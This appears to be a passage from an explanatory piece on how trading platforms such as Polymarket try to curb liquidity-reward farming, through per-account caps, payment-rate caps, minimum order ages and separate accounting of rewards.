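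Caps on what one account can earn are easy to evade with more accounts. Gu's borrowed accounts and virtual servers show that even brokers, which have to identify their customers, can miss this evasion. A cap on the rate of payment is stronger because splitting an order among accounts doesn't raise the rate. The changes in Toronto and at Nasdaq are evidence that traders respond to that rate. But a cap on taker fees limits rebates only indirectly, because an exchange can add its own money, as the one Gu used did.

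Delays such as the minimum order age ensure that other traders have at least a brief chance to trade against an order before it earns a reward. A bot can still satisfy the rule by leaving its orders up while nothing is happening and canceling them when news seems likely. Polymarket's rules include no figures on whether the minimum age reduced farming. The deposit wallets that Polymarket introduced to prevent failed trades have a much better record.

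An operator can record rewards separately from trading results to protect itself without waiting for a platform to act. In the earlier example of the bot quoting 1 cent from the midpoint, separate records would show the daily trading loss that the $20 reward hides. To test whether a wider quote would do better, the operator could quote at 2 cents on randomly chosen days and compare the totals. Polymarket's daily earnings figures can separate its own rewards from sponsored ones.

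This safeguard is based on arithmetic rather than an experiment with operators, and it doesn't protect a customer whose operator keeps the payment. A fast trader who can estimate the reward could also adapt. If the operator withdraws the bot only when trading losses exceed the $20 reward, the trader has a reason to take slightly less than $20 a day. The operator would then roughly break even, and Polymarket would in effect fund the trader's gain.
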